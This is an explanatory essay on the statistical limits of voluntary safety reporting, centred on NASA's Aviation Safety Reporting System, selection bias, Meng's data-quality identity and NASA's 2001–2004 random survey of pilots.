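# Whether voluntary safety reports can support statistical inference about risk

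## How safety reports are made and what it takes to infer risk from them

A voluntary safety report describes an event or hazard that the reporter had no legal duty to report to the system that received it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, nurses, doctors and patients file these reports when something goes wrong or nearly does, often under a promise of confidentiality and sometimes of protection from punishment. One of the oldest and largest systems is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) has run since 1976 for the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

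The founders of these systems wanted to learn about hazards before they killed anyone. Analysts with a collection of two million reports can also count them. They tabulate reports by type, year and place, and train software to sort the narratives (the free-text part of the reports) into categories. They would like the counts to reflect the event rate, which is the number of events, reported or not, divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity in which events could occur, such as flights, patient days or doses. Whether the counts reflect this rate depends on how an event becomes a database entry.

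### From event to record

Suppose an airliner climbs 300 feet above its assigned altitude and the crew brings it back down. Somebody has to notice the error before anyone can report it. *Evaluating incident learning systems and safety culture in two radiation oncology departments* describes a survey of 94 hospital staff, 46 of whom had filed no report in the previous six months. Thirty-four of those 46 said they had noticed no incident. Some of them surely had no incident to notice, but the survey results don't distinguish them from colleagues who missed one.

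Someone who notices an event must then judge it worth reporting. *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) examined this step at a Dutch chemical plant. The plant had a healthy near-miss system, with about two reports a day and a guarantee against punishment, yet operators almost never reported their own errors. For 15 working days, 21 operators kept confidential diaries of every mistake of their own that they caught and corrected. They recorded 33 and said they would have reported three. Their reasons for not reporting were that the event held no lesson, that it did not belong in the system, that they had fixed it, or that it had no consequences. None mentioned fear or shame, which some managers had expected. The operators rated the potential consequences as no less serious than those of the incidents normally reported at the plant. Three in 33 is 9%, but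 with so few cases a standard 95% interval runs from about 2% to 24%, and the figure is based on what operators said they would have done.

People also need to know about the reporting system and have time to use it. In the *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting*, which covered about 5,800 junior doctors, 45.1% named the time a report takes as a barrier, 32.5% did not know the criteria for reporting and 18.0% did not know the procedure. Only 6.3% felt that a report would bring punishment. In the research literature, by contrast, fear of adverse consequences is the most frequently mentioned barrier, accounting for 161 of the 748 mentions that *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* collected from 110 articles. But how often articles mention a barrier does not measure how many people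 face it.

The FAA waives the fine or licence suspension for an inadvertent violation if, among other conditions, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, written while he directed ASRS, Reynard gave two motives for reporting, this personal advantage and the wish for a safer system. He wrote that people admit to human error in more than 70% of ASRS reports. Because pilots have this incentive to report their errors, the figure is not evidence that they make more errors than Dutch plant operators do.

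Finally, staff decide which reports to keep. NASA's analysts merge multiple reports of the same event into one record, and fewer than 20% of submitted reports reach the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

The chance that an event becomes a database record depends on two probabilities. The reporting probability is the chance that an event of a given kind produces at least one report. The inclusion probability is the chance that a reported event ends up as a record in the database the analyst uses. The reporting probability is the product of the probabilities of several steps. If people notice 80% of events, think half of those worth reporting, know how to report in 70% of the remaining cases and file in 30% of what is left, the reporting probability is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 8%. For a hazard that people notice only 20% of the time, with all else the same, it is about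 2%.

The number of witnesses also affects whether an event is reported. If each witness has a 20% chance of filing, independently of the others, an event that only one pilot sees has a 20% chance of being reported. For an event that two pilots and a controller see, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Real witnesses talk to each other, so independence is a simplification, but more witnesses should still make a report more likely.

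### The biases this creates

Under-reporting alone would be manageable. If people always reported exactly one in ten events of every kind, in every place, analysts could compare counts directly and multiply by ten to get the total. The harm comes from selection bias, the error that arises when reported events differ systematically from unreported ones.

Part of it comes from who reports. In the radiation oncology survey, 44 of 69 radiation therapists had filed a report in six months, against one of 11 oncologists, so most of the hazards in the database will be ones that therapists see. Who reports also depends on the channels available, not just on willingness to report. After a separate reporting programme for American air traffic controllers began, controllers' share of ASRS's annual intake rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Controllers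 had probably not begun to see ten times as many problems. Airlines also have their own channel for forwarding reports, which private pilots lack. In a 2025 filing, the *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected 126,000 ASRS reports a year, 107,100 of them forwarded by airline partners.

Health professionals report more readily when a patient has come to harm, and near misses tend to go unreported, according to research that van der Schaaf and Kanse review. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* summarises a study of 229 Jordanian nurses, 51.5% of whom thought that a medication error should be "serious" before anyone reports it.

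Self-protection can lead people to report an event or to withhold it. Immunity encourages them to report events that broke a rule, but not equally dangerous events that broke none. Where people can lose their jobs over a report, they have reason to withhold the events that broke a rule. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation describes countries where pilots and controllers may be dismissed after a loss of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. The reported rate at a facility there will probably be zero, and the true rate is unknown.

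Publicity can increase reporting by everyone at once, even when events are no more frequent. Heavy news coverage of an accident, or a campaign by the reporting system's staff, can teach people what to look for and remind them that the form exists.

The narratives themselves can also be distorted. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in clear air turbulence often differ considerably from the flight data recorder's measurements. Reporters also know how the event ended, which makes the cues that pointed to that ending look plainer than they did at the time. A reporter who wants immunity has a reason to present the lapse favorably. Reynard conceded that first-hand accounts are subject to the reporter's "biases and fears", and his analysts had no mandate to check a story with anyone else. NASA still does not verify or validate reports, as its *ASRS Database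 Online* page warns users. An analyst who sorts narratives by cause or severity therefore relies on the reporters' versions of events, and errors in those versions add to any bias in which events the database includes.

### A model of the count

A single equation holds most of this together:

**expected records = events × reporting probability × inclusion probability + false or duplicate reports**

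The equation gives an "expected" count because the actual count varies by chance. If the right-hand side is 50, the actual count in a given year may well be 43 or 58. Textbook statistical methods handle this variation well, but they don't handle an unknown reporting probability.

Leave false and duplicate reports aside for a moment, and compare two hazards, A and B. Dividing one equation by the other gives

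records of A ÷ records of B = (events of A ÷ events of B) × (reporting × inclusion probability for A) ÷ (reporting × inclusion probability for B)

The records preserve the true proportions only if the last ratio equals one, which requires the product of the reporting and inclusion probabilities to be the same for both hazards. A high inclusion probability could offset a low reporting probability, but analysts can't rely on that, so in practice each probability must be the same for both hazards. The same formula applies to trends, with two years in place of two hazards. The change in records equals the change in events only if the probabilities stayed constant.

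In a hypothetical example, hazard A produces 1,000 events, of which people report 5%, and hazard B produces 200, of which people report 50%. If staff keep every report, the database holds 50 reports of A and 100 of B. A makes up 83% of the events but 33% of the reports. An agency that set priorities by share of reports would put B first, although A happens five times as often. The reports distort the ratio of A to B by a factor of ten, which is the ratio of the two reporting probabilities, and no one could detect the distortion from the 150 reports alone. If a campaign then doubled the reporting probability for A to 10%, reports of A would double even if the number of events stayed the same.

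An analyst can also use the equation to estimate the number of events from the number of reports. With 100 genuine reports of different events, and good grounds to believe that the reporting probability is between 10% and 50%, the analyst can estimate that there were between 200 (100 ÷ 0.5) and 1,000 (100 ÷ 0.1) events, allowing for chance. If the 100 are records in a database that keeps one reported event in five, the range becomes 1,000 to 5,000. If up to ten of the original 100 reports could be false, the lower end of the first range drops from 200 to 180.

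Even an estimate with a fivefold range can show which of two hazards is more common. Suppose the analyst in the example of A and B knows only that people report between 2% and 10% of A events and between 25% and 75% of B events. Then there were 500 to 2,500 A events and 133 to 400 B events. The ranges do not overlap, so A is more common despite having half as many reports. This conclusion depends on the limits on the reporting probabilities, which have to come from somewhere other than the reports.

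### Why more reports do not cure the bias

A large database does not average such problems away, and *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows why. Meng, a statistician at Harvard, started from an agency's question about whether to trust a 5% survey sample or an administrative data set that covers 80% of the population.

His answer applies to safety reports as follows. Take every event that happened. Mark each one 1 if a record of it exists and 0 if not, and separately mark it 1 if it is of the type under study and 0 if not. The share of that type among the records, minus its true share among all events, equals the covariance of the two marks divided by *f*, the fraction of events with a record. Written out with a correlation in place of the covariance, this is

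**error in the share = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ**

Here ρ is the correlation between being recorded and being of the type counted, and σ is the standard deviation of the second mark, which is largest when half of all events are of that type. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity follows from algebra and holds however people came to report, provided that the recorded values are correct. Misjudged distances, misread narratives and errors by a classifier (software that assigns reports to categories) all violate that condition.

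Meng then asks how many events, drawn truly at random, would give an equally accurate answer. This effective sample size is about

*f* ÷ (1 − *f*) × 1 ÷ ρ²

With 5% of events recorded and a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is 0.0526 × 400, or about 21. The formula doesn't include the number of records, so a database with 500 records out of 10,000 events and one with 50,000 out of a million are both equivalent to a random sample of about 21 events.

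Even a correlation of 0.05 can cause a large error. For a type that makes up half of all events, it arises when 6.1% of that type and 3.9% of the rest get into the database, a difference that any of the biases above could easily produce. The records would then show a share of 61% where the truth is 50%. With 50,000 records, the textbook margin of error would be less than half a percentage point either way, but the estimate would be off by 11 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With the recorded fraction and the correlation fixed, the error measured in conventional standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size, as *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) works out for close elections. The earlier example of A and B is far worse, with a correlation of −0.51 and an effective sample size of 0.56.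 Picking one event at random and assuming that all events are of its type would, on average, give a smaller squared error than the 150 reports.

Collecting reports for longer doesn't increase the effective sample size, but recording a larger fraction of events can. Running a system for twenty years instead of one, with 5% of events recorded throughout, produces twenty times as many records but leaves the effective size at 21. Raising the recorded fraction to 50% increases it to 400 if the correlation stays the same. The correlation may change, though, because a reporting campaign that reaches only one profession can add records while making them less representative.

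The correlation also can't be calculated from the database alone, because every event there has a record, so the first of the two marks, whether an event has a record, never varies. Meng could estimate the correlation for the 2016 US presidential election because the final vote counts were available. It was about −0.005 for people's stated intention to vote for Donald Trump, enough to make 2.3 million survey answers only as informative as about 400 random ones. Safety analysts have no equivalent of the final vote count. The closest they have is a reference count, which is an independent count of the same events from instruments, record review or a random survey.

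In *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) group the main methods for correcting such samples by how they reduce the correlation. One approach estimates each unit's chance of getting into the data and weights it by the inverse, so a record with a 5% chance counts as twenty events. Another uses known characteristics, such as aircraft type and phase of flight, to predict the outcome for the whole population. It assumes that these characteristics relate to the outcome in the same way for cases inside and outside the data. Both approaches require outside information about the population or a model of the selection. Kawano and colleagues state that the sample alone cannot identify the correlation.

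*Big data, big problems* (2021) criticizes Meng's measure in reply to a paper that had used it to fault two very large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. The reply objects that the measure leaves out every survey error except sampling bias, and that it "does not help judge the suitability of a survey for tracking trends". This criticism is fair, and it matters for safety reports. A database can give a very poor estimate of a hazard's level and still show whether the hazard is rising or falling, if the bias stays constant. Meng himself insists that data quality always depends on the purpose, so it makes little sense to ask whether voluntary reports are good data without saying what they will be used for.

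### Five questions

The easiest question to answer from voluntary reports is whether a hazard exists, because one true report is enough, whatever the reporting probability. In 2023 NASA passed on a notice about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport committed to repainting and enlarging a painted X and moving it closer to the runway edge. It didn't need to know how many pilots the old X had confused. An absence of reports doesn't show that there is no hazard, since people may have failed to notice it or been afraid to report it.

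The number of distinct, genuine events in the reports is the minimum number that occurred, because no reporting probability can exceed 100%. To get this number, analysts must count three reports of the same altitude deviation as one event and remove false reports.

A rise in reports supports the conclusion that a hazard is becoming more frequent only if the reporting and inclusion probabilities held steady, or if the rise is too large for any plausible change in them to explain. If reports grew by 50% and the chance that an event produced a record grew by at most 30%, then events grew by at least 15%, since 1.5 ÷ 1.3 is about 1.15. Estimating the risk per flight also requires the number of flights. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, but airlines had grounded much of their fleets in the pandemic. Without the number of flights, we can't tell from this fall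 whether an average flight became safer. The FAA advises that ASRS data should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends.

Risk can be compared between places or hazards only if events are equally likely to be reported in each, or if the reporting probabilities can be bounded tightly enough to tell the risks apart. Two hospitals with the same patients and the same errors will produce different counts if one punishes people who report. If the places differ in size, the analyst also has to divide the counts by exposure, and the right measure of exposure depends on the hazard. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) lists aircraft departures, passenger departures and flight hours as the usual measures in aviation. A landing hazard measured per flight hour will look rarer at an airline with long routes than at one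 with short routes, even if every landing carries the same risk.

Estimating the rate itself requires the most information: a cleaned count, actual values or bounds for both probabilities, and exposure. Meng's identity does not provide the rate, because it concerns the make-up of the events and takes their total as given. The National Research Council, whose committee wrote the 2009 assessment, held that nobody can obtain statistically valid estimates from ASRS data because they are not a probability sample, in which a known chance mechanism picks the cases. Elsewhere the committee allows that other kinds of samples can support inference with additional assumptions, and the bounds above are an example of such inference.

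Its own comparison with crime helps show when the assumptions are mild. The United States counts crimes both through police reports and through a survey of a random sample of households. The two sources give similar numbers for some serious crimes, which victims usually report. For other categories they can differ widely, partly because some crimes are never reported to the police.

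## NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. They descended to 1,800 feet too early, and the aircraft hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper that makes the case for confidential reporting, the United pilots reported the incident through their company's new internal programme, and United cautioned its own pilots, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

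The FAA started a national reporting programme in May 1975 and offered a limited waiver of discipline to people who used it. Reynard recalled that people in aviation had misgivings about sending sensitive reports to the agency that enforces the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over, since NASA has no power to punish pilots and wanted data on human error for its own research. ASRS opened on April 15, 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA.

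If TWA's pilots had heard about the United flight, that one report might have prevented the crash. ASRS still works best on problems like this, where a single report may be enough to prevent an accident.

### The waiver and the people it motivates

Reporters get two kinds of protection. An FAA regulation from 1979 bars the agency from using ASRS reports in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, from radar for instance, and here the waiver matters. The FAA can record a finding that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the case meets four conditions, which NASA reproduces from the FAA's circular:

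- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and nothing that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person to have committed any violation in the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

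The waiver applies even when the FAA already knows about the violation. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) gives the example of a controller who tells a pilot of a "possible pilot deviation" and gives them a phone number to call. That pilot has a stronger reason to file within ten days than one who broke the same rule unnoticed. We should therefore expect ASRS to over-represent rule violations that somebody else detected. If better radar software flagged smaller altitude errors, reports of altitude errors would probably rise even if pilots flew as before.

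The five-year condition also affects who reports. The FAA can still record a finding against a pilot who uses the waiver, and that pilot may then be unable to use it again for five years. Pilots with a recent violation therefore have the least to gain from reporting another.

The ASRS database excludes accidents and crimes. NASA forwards accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and reports of crimes to the authorities, in both cases with the reporter's identity. The exclusion makes legal sense, but it removes the worst outcomes from the data, so an analyst can't use ASRS to estimate how often a near collision becomes a collision.

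It is hard to say how much of the intake the waiver explains. The FAA says that filing to minimise one's own culpability is increasingly the exception, but gives no figures. In *Part 135 and Business Operator Low Altitude Events* (2024), Koteskey and Hooey, who work for ASRS, broke down the 131,224 reports it received in the year to September 2024. Airline pilots wrote 52.1%, flight attendants 15.7%, and private and other general aviation pilots 14.4%. Flight attendants probably have less to fear from the FAA than pilots do, so the waiver is unlikely to be their main motive. Airlines forward most of the reports, so many people report to ASRS by filling in a company form.

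### From report to public record

NASA's analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. Two of them screen each report within five working days, assign it to broad categories and decide how urgently to handle it. The analysts combine reports of the same event into one record, then choose which reports deserve full analysis. An analyst codes the events in those reports using a standard list of categories, sometimes after telephoning the reporter to clarify details. A colleague checks the coding, and the record enters the public database without names or exact times. NASA destroys the original reports. It keeps the broad categories for every report it receives, but the public can search only the fully coded records.

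Those records have therefore been selected twice, first by the people who chose to report and then by the NASA analysts who chose what to publish. The second selection is not random either. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, described the analysts' choice as subjective and estimated that they selected about 13% of all reports from 2008 to 2011, but about 22% of controllers' reports. They always included near midair collisions, loss of control, critical equipment problems, severe conflicts on the ground, and controlled flight toward terrain, in which a working aircraft heads for the ground. NASA's anniversary newsletter, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), describes the database as the home of the "most engaging, pertinent reports".

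Always publishing certain types of report can greatly change their share of the public database. Suppose that NASA receives 100,000 reports, that 5,000 are of the types it always includes, and that it publishes 13,000 in all. Ignoring the merging of reports, it publishes all 5,000 of those but only 8,000 of the other 95,000, or 8.4%. The always-included types then make up 5% of the reports received and 38% of those published. This distortion adds to any bias in who reported, and it would remain even if more people were willing to report.

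The overall mix of reporters is a poor guide to who reports any particular hazard, as an example in Koteskey and Hooey's slides shows. They searched the database for private, business and air-taxi flights that came too close to terrain between January 2021 and July 2024, and found 732 records. Controllers accounted for 298 of the 740 reporters on those records, or 40%. Yet controllers wrote only 3.2% of all reports in the year to September 2024, and about 16% of those from controllers, general aviation pilots and air-taxi pilots combined. Controllers can see a low aircraft on radar when its pilot is unaware of the danger, which may explain much of the gap. NASA's preference for controllers' reports, if it still holds, would widen it.

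Linda Connell, then the director of ASRS, told Rosenkrans that flat funding also limited how many reports her staff could select. If staff could fully analyse 10,000 reports a year, they would publish 15% of those from a year like 2020 and 9% from a year like 2023. The number published would stay the same while the number submitted rose by 62%. A researcher who plots public records by year, or runs a topic model (an algorithm that finds groups of words that occur together) on their narratives, may be measuring the staff's capacity as well as what people reported.

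### What moves the intake

The number of reports received avoids the second selection, and NASA publishes it by year. Koteskey and Hooey give these figures:

| Year | Reports received | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 80,840 | |
| 2014 | 90,100 | +11% |
| 2015 | 92,228 | +2% |
| 2016 | 91,970 | 0% |
| 2017 | 94,302 | +3% |
| 2018 | 99,010 | +5% |
| 2019 | 107,879 | +9% |
| 2020 | 65,656 | −39% |
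| 2021 | 85,541 | +30% |
| 2022 | 95,509 | +12% |
| 2023 | 106,087 | +11% |
| 2024, to October 31 | 112,816 | |

Three things can change such a series:

**reports = flights × events per flight × reports per event**

Only the middle factor, events per flight, concerns safety. The pandemic reduced the number of flights in 2020. If flights also fell by 39%, that alone could explain the drop in reports. If they fell by half, reports per flight rose by 22%, perhaps because pilots out of practice made more mistakes, or because they had more time to write them up. Even with exact flight counts, an analyst would need a reference count of the events themselves to separate events per flight from reports per event.

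Koteskey and Hooey described the 130,000 or more reports forecast for 2024 as a return to pre-pandemic levels, but 130,000 is about a fifth more than ASRS received in 2019. Unless flights also grew by a fifth, people were filing more reports per flight. Intake stayed high in 2025, averaging 11,000 reports a month, according to the trade publication AIN (2025).

The evidence that reporting changed is much stronger over the system's whole life. ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, a 22-fold increase. American air traffic has grown far less than that since 1976, and flying has not become many times more dangerous, so most of the growth must come from people filing more reports about the events they see. Filing is certainly easier now that few reports are made on paper. In 2025, NASA expected only 240 paper reports out of 126,000 a year.

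The jump in controllers' share of reports, mentioned earlier, is the clearest natural experiment. The FAA set up a separate scheme for controllers, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, and ASRS began processing copies of its reports on November 12, 2009. Controllers had sent ASRS 1,689 reports directly in 2006, their highest number between 2001 and 2011. In 2011 they sent 56 directly, but another 7,826 arrived through the new programme, according to Rosenkrans. Counting only direct reports would show a 97% fall in five years, but the total from both channels rose almost fivefold, and the timing strongly suggests that the new channel caused the increase.

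Controllers' share of reports later fell back from about 10% to 3.2% in the year to September 2024. That 3.2% is roughly 4,200 reports, about half as many as came through their programme in 2010. Fewer things may have gone wrong, controllers may have grown tired of reporting, or fewer of their reports may have reached NASA. The intake figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

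Reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's reporting programme for charter and business operators declined during the first half of 2025. The foundation suggested seasonal effects, better training and improved safety as possible reasons, but cautioned that employees might simply have participated less. AIN considered lower participation more likely because ASRS volumes had stayed high. This is weak evidence because airline pilots and flight attendants write two-thirds of ASRS reports and air-taxi crews only 2.6%, so charter pilots could change their reporting habits or their flying without visibly affecting the ASRS total.

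### The official caveats and the lower bound

NASA has warned users about these limits for years. Its *Altitude Deviations* (2008), a set of 50 database records, came with a memorandum telling recipients that they could not infer from the reports how common a problem was. In an accompanying caveat, NASA explained that ASRS received several thousand reports of altitude deviations a year, which might be more than half of all those that occurred or "just a small fraction". Near midair collisions might seem more concentrated in one area than another only because pilots in the first were more willing to report them. The FAA's advice against using ASRS data for distributions or trends, quoted earlier, rests on the same reasoning. NASA also conceded in its paper on the case for confidential reporting that people sometimes treat the reports as representative anyway. Between 2001 and 2004, it surveyed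 a random sample of pilots to estimate rates directly.

The 50 records show why the warning is needed. Their summaries place 21 (42%) at Teterboro, a New Jersey airport popular with corporate jets. Most of the 21 concern crews who climbed too early on a departure procedure that required them to hold a low altitude, usually 1,500 feet. One crew misread a distance, another set the wrong altitude in the cockpit, and another lost the navigation signal it needed when a computer automatically tuned to a different beacon. Because so many crews made the same error for different reasons, the procedure is probably hard to fly. This finding is valuable, but the records don't support the conclusion that Teterboro produced 42% of the country's altitude deviations. Controllers there may have been quick to tell crews about deviations, which gave the crews a reason to file reports, and NASA's analysts may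 have taken a particular interest in the procedure.

NASA does make one statistical claim for the data. If ASRS received a hypothetical 881 reports of track deviations in a year, then at least 881 such events must have occurred. As worded, the claim is wrong, because more than one person can report the same event. For example, six reports in the altitude set describe only three events. One record combines an airline first officer's report with a controller's, and two others each combine reports by a captain and a first officer.

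Merging may still miss some duplicates. Two records in the set have accession numbers nine apart and the same one-sentence summary, which describes a corporate jet captain exceeding the 1,500-foot limit at Teterboro. They could describe two flights, since many crews made that mistake, or one event entered twice. Outside users have little information to check this, because the public records in the set give the time of an event only as a month and a six-hour window.

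Some records describe events that may not have happened. In another Teterboro record, a controller told a crew that they had climbed above 1,500 feet too soon, and the crew disagreed. The waiver gave them good reason to report it anyway, and NASA's slogan for potential reporters is "When in doubt, fill it out!" Other records describe real events that don't match the heading. One summary in the altitude set describes a mismatch between a chart and a flight computer at San José del Cabo, Mexico, and mentions no deviation.

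If, for example, the 881 reports averaged 1.5 per event, and a tenth of the events were mistaken or belonged in another category, the defensible minimum would be about 529 events, 40% below NASA's figure.

For most event types in the public database, the minimum is more reliable than this suggests because analysts leave out so many real events. If they publish one in ten reported events of some type, 100 records represent about 1,000 reported events, and 500 would remain even if half were false. Near midair collisions lack this margin as long as NASA publishes every report of them, so their minimum holds only if enough real events went unreported to offset the errors.

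The number of reports of a hazard, corrected for duplicates and doubtful reports, is a reasonably sound lower bound on how often it occurred, and it is useful when even that minimum is alarming. But lower bounds can't rank two hazards by frequency, because a hazard with at least 200 occurrences could still be more common than one with at least 500.

### Finding hazards

NASA and the FAA recommend uses that require much less of the data than statistical inference does. When a report points to a hazard, NASA can send an anonymized alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023 it sent one about the Gipper navigation beacon, where air traffic control may ask aircraft to fly a holding pattern. An FAA office found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the pattern, so a crew could have followed its chart correctly and flown where the controller did not expect it.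 The office told NASA that it was alerting the Chicago control centre and that the charts should be corrected by October 5.

Nearly every weakness discussed so far was harmless in this case. The FAA could verify the discrepancy by comparing two charts, so it did not matter that NASA had not investigated. The number of reports and the reporters' motives did not affect the correction.

Some alerts concern problems that are already known. When an alert was issued about ramp procedures at Charlotte in 2023, the airport already knew of the problem and had traced it to a ramp controller who gave a crew wrong instructions. A false or outdated alert takes up a few hours of somebody's time, whereas a false estimate of risk can misdirect a whole safety budget. This is a good reason to accept unverified reports as a basis for alerts but be strict about using them to estimate risk.

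The number of alerts has not risen in proportion to the number of reports. NASA lists 1,556 alerts from 2014 to 2023, about one for every 600 reports received, compared with about one for every 190 before 2014. This is roughly what one would expect of a system for identifying distinct hazards, since the fiftieth report of a misleading sign adds little to the first. Limits on staff time could also produce this pattern.

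NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to larger reforms, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. Nobody can say how many accidents these changes prevented. Reynard thought it reasonable to assert that ASRS had saved lives, but admitted that "It is impossible to document a non-event." The evidence that ASRS finds hazards consists of cases like the Gipper charts, in which someone can trace a repair back to a report.

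### The 2026 order on voluntary safety information

ASRS continues as before, but on October 28, 2026, the FAA finalised an order extending legal protection to another stream of voluntary information, which companies and other organisations share through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, explains that safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records from participants outside the FAA will generally be exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. The protection can last indefinitely but excludes information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct and substance abuse. The FAA may still release aggregated or de-identified data.

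In its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), the FAA argued that airlines, manufacturers and unions would be reluctant to share sensitive material that might become public, and that their early submissions may be incomplete or unreliable. Both arguments are plausible, but the FAA did not estimate how much information had been withheld for fear of disclosure.

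If the order works, organisations will submit more safety issues to the team's central registry. The number of submissions will then rise after October 2026 because of legal protection, much as controllers' reports rose after 2009 when a new channel opened. Outsiders will also find the registry harder to check than ASRS, which removes names and publishes a selection of narratives. The public will see material from the new registry only if the FAA or the team releases it.

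## NASA's random survey of pilots, 2001–2004

NASA knew that ASRS could not supply event rates, and in 1997 it began developing a survey that might supply them. For the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), interviewers telephoned randomly chosen pilots and asked how often each of about 90 kinds of event had happened to them in the previous two months. The survey did not depend on pilots thinking an event worth reporting, knowing about a form or wanting protection from the FAA. NASA meant to extend it to controllers, mechanics and flight attendants and then find another organisation to run it permanently, according to *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

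As an example of how publicity affects voluntary reporting, the director of ASRS said that reports of wrong-runway use jumped in 2006 after a crew in Kentucky crashed while trying to take off from a runway too short for their aircraft.

### Why random selection allows a margin of error

In the simplest kind of probability sample, everyone on a list has the same chance of selection. Whether interviewers call a pilot then has nothing to do with what happened on that pilot's flights. In Meng's formula, the correlation between being in the data and having had the event is zero except for the luck of the draw, and statisticians can calculate how much luck to expect. If a share *p* of *n* sampled pilots had the event, the 95% margin is about

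**1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)**

If 2% of 7,000 sampled pilots had the event, the margin of error is a third of a percentage point either way. Pilots need not all have the same chance of selection, as long as the analyst knows each chance and weights the answers accordingly.

The margin of error doesn't include errors from an incomplete list of pilots, from pilots who don't answer, or from badly worded questions. These errors caused most of the problems with NAOMS, and the National Research Council warns that nobody can measure them from the sample itself.

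### Whom NASA called and what it asked

NASA sampled pilots and asked about all their recent flights, because a random sample of flights, though ideal, would have been far too expensive. It had no complete list of airline pilots, so it started with the FAA's public register of some 640,000 pilots of every kind. From these it kept the pilots who lived in the United States and held an airline transport certificate, a multi-engine rating and a flight engineer certificate. GAO puts the result at about 37,000 pilots, out of perhaps 100,000 who flew for airlines.

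The flight engineer requirement probably skewed the sample the most. Older jets carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, and many pilots started in that job. Newer jets don't have one, so pilots who hold the certificate tend to be older and to fly the largest aircraft. Pilots could also remove their names from the public register starting in 2000. By 2008, 36% of flight engineer certificate holders had done so, compared with 6% of all pilots.

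The National Research Council compared the mix of aircraft in the survey with government traffic statistics for the same years. The last column of the table below shows the weight that would bring each group to its true share.

| Aircraft size | Share in survey | Share in traffic statistics | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-body | 29.2% | 17.0% | 0.58 |
| Large | 16.0% | 16.1% | 1.01 |
| Medium | 48.3% | 48.2% | 1.00 |
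| Small | 6.5% | 18.7% | 2.88 |

Weighting can correct for differences between pilots of large and small aircraft, but not between pilots of the same aircraft with and without the certificate, because the main sample includes only certificate holders.

NASA chose telephone interviews partly because of a trial with 600 pilots. In the trial, mailed questionnaires cost $67 each and had a 70% response rate, while telephone interviews cost $85 each, had an 81% response rate and left no question unanswered. From April 2001 to December 2004, interviewers completed about 25,000 interviews with airline pilots. Connors, Mauro and Statler (2012), who worked on the project, reported in *The National Aviation Operational Monitoring Service (NAOMS)* that 81% of the eligible pilots whom interviewers contacted responded. But interviewers never located about a quarter of the pilots in the sample. After accounting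 for these pilots, GAO calculated a response rate of 64% to 67%, and the National Research Council calculated 69%.

That is still a good response rate for a long telephone survey, but the missing pilots could bias the results. Suppose that 2% of those who answered had some event, and that the missing 31% had it anywhere from half to twice as often. The true figure would then lie between 1.7% and 2.6%, a wider range than the margin of error.

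Interviewers asked each pilot how many hours and flight legs (single flights from takeoff to landing) they had flown, and then how many times each event had happened. Analysts calculated event rates by dividing the number of events by the number of legs or hours, so 560 bird strikes in 280,000 legs would be 2 per 1,000 legs. They used legs for events that mostly occur around takeoff and landing, and hours for events that can occur at any time.

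### Memory and rare events

Jon Krosnick of Stanford, the project's survey expert, tested how far back pilots could remember. He asked five of them to fill in a calendar from memory with every takeoff and landing of the past four weeks, then to fill it in again from their logbooks. He recommended asking about one week only. But pilots remember an engine failure for much longer than a routine takeoff, and a one-week period would have included very few serious events. NASA tried 30, 60 and 90 days and settled on 60.

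The National Research Council reported that longer recall periods produced more events but lower rates, which suggests that pilots forgot some of the older events. Short periods may have made the rates too high, because pilots in the trial wanted to mention incidents that fell just outside the period. GAO also noted possible over-reporting when interviewers asked about one week. Forgetting could have made the 60-day rates too low, but nobody checked the events against records to find out by how much.

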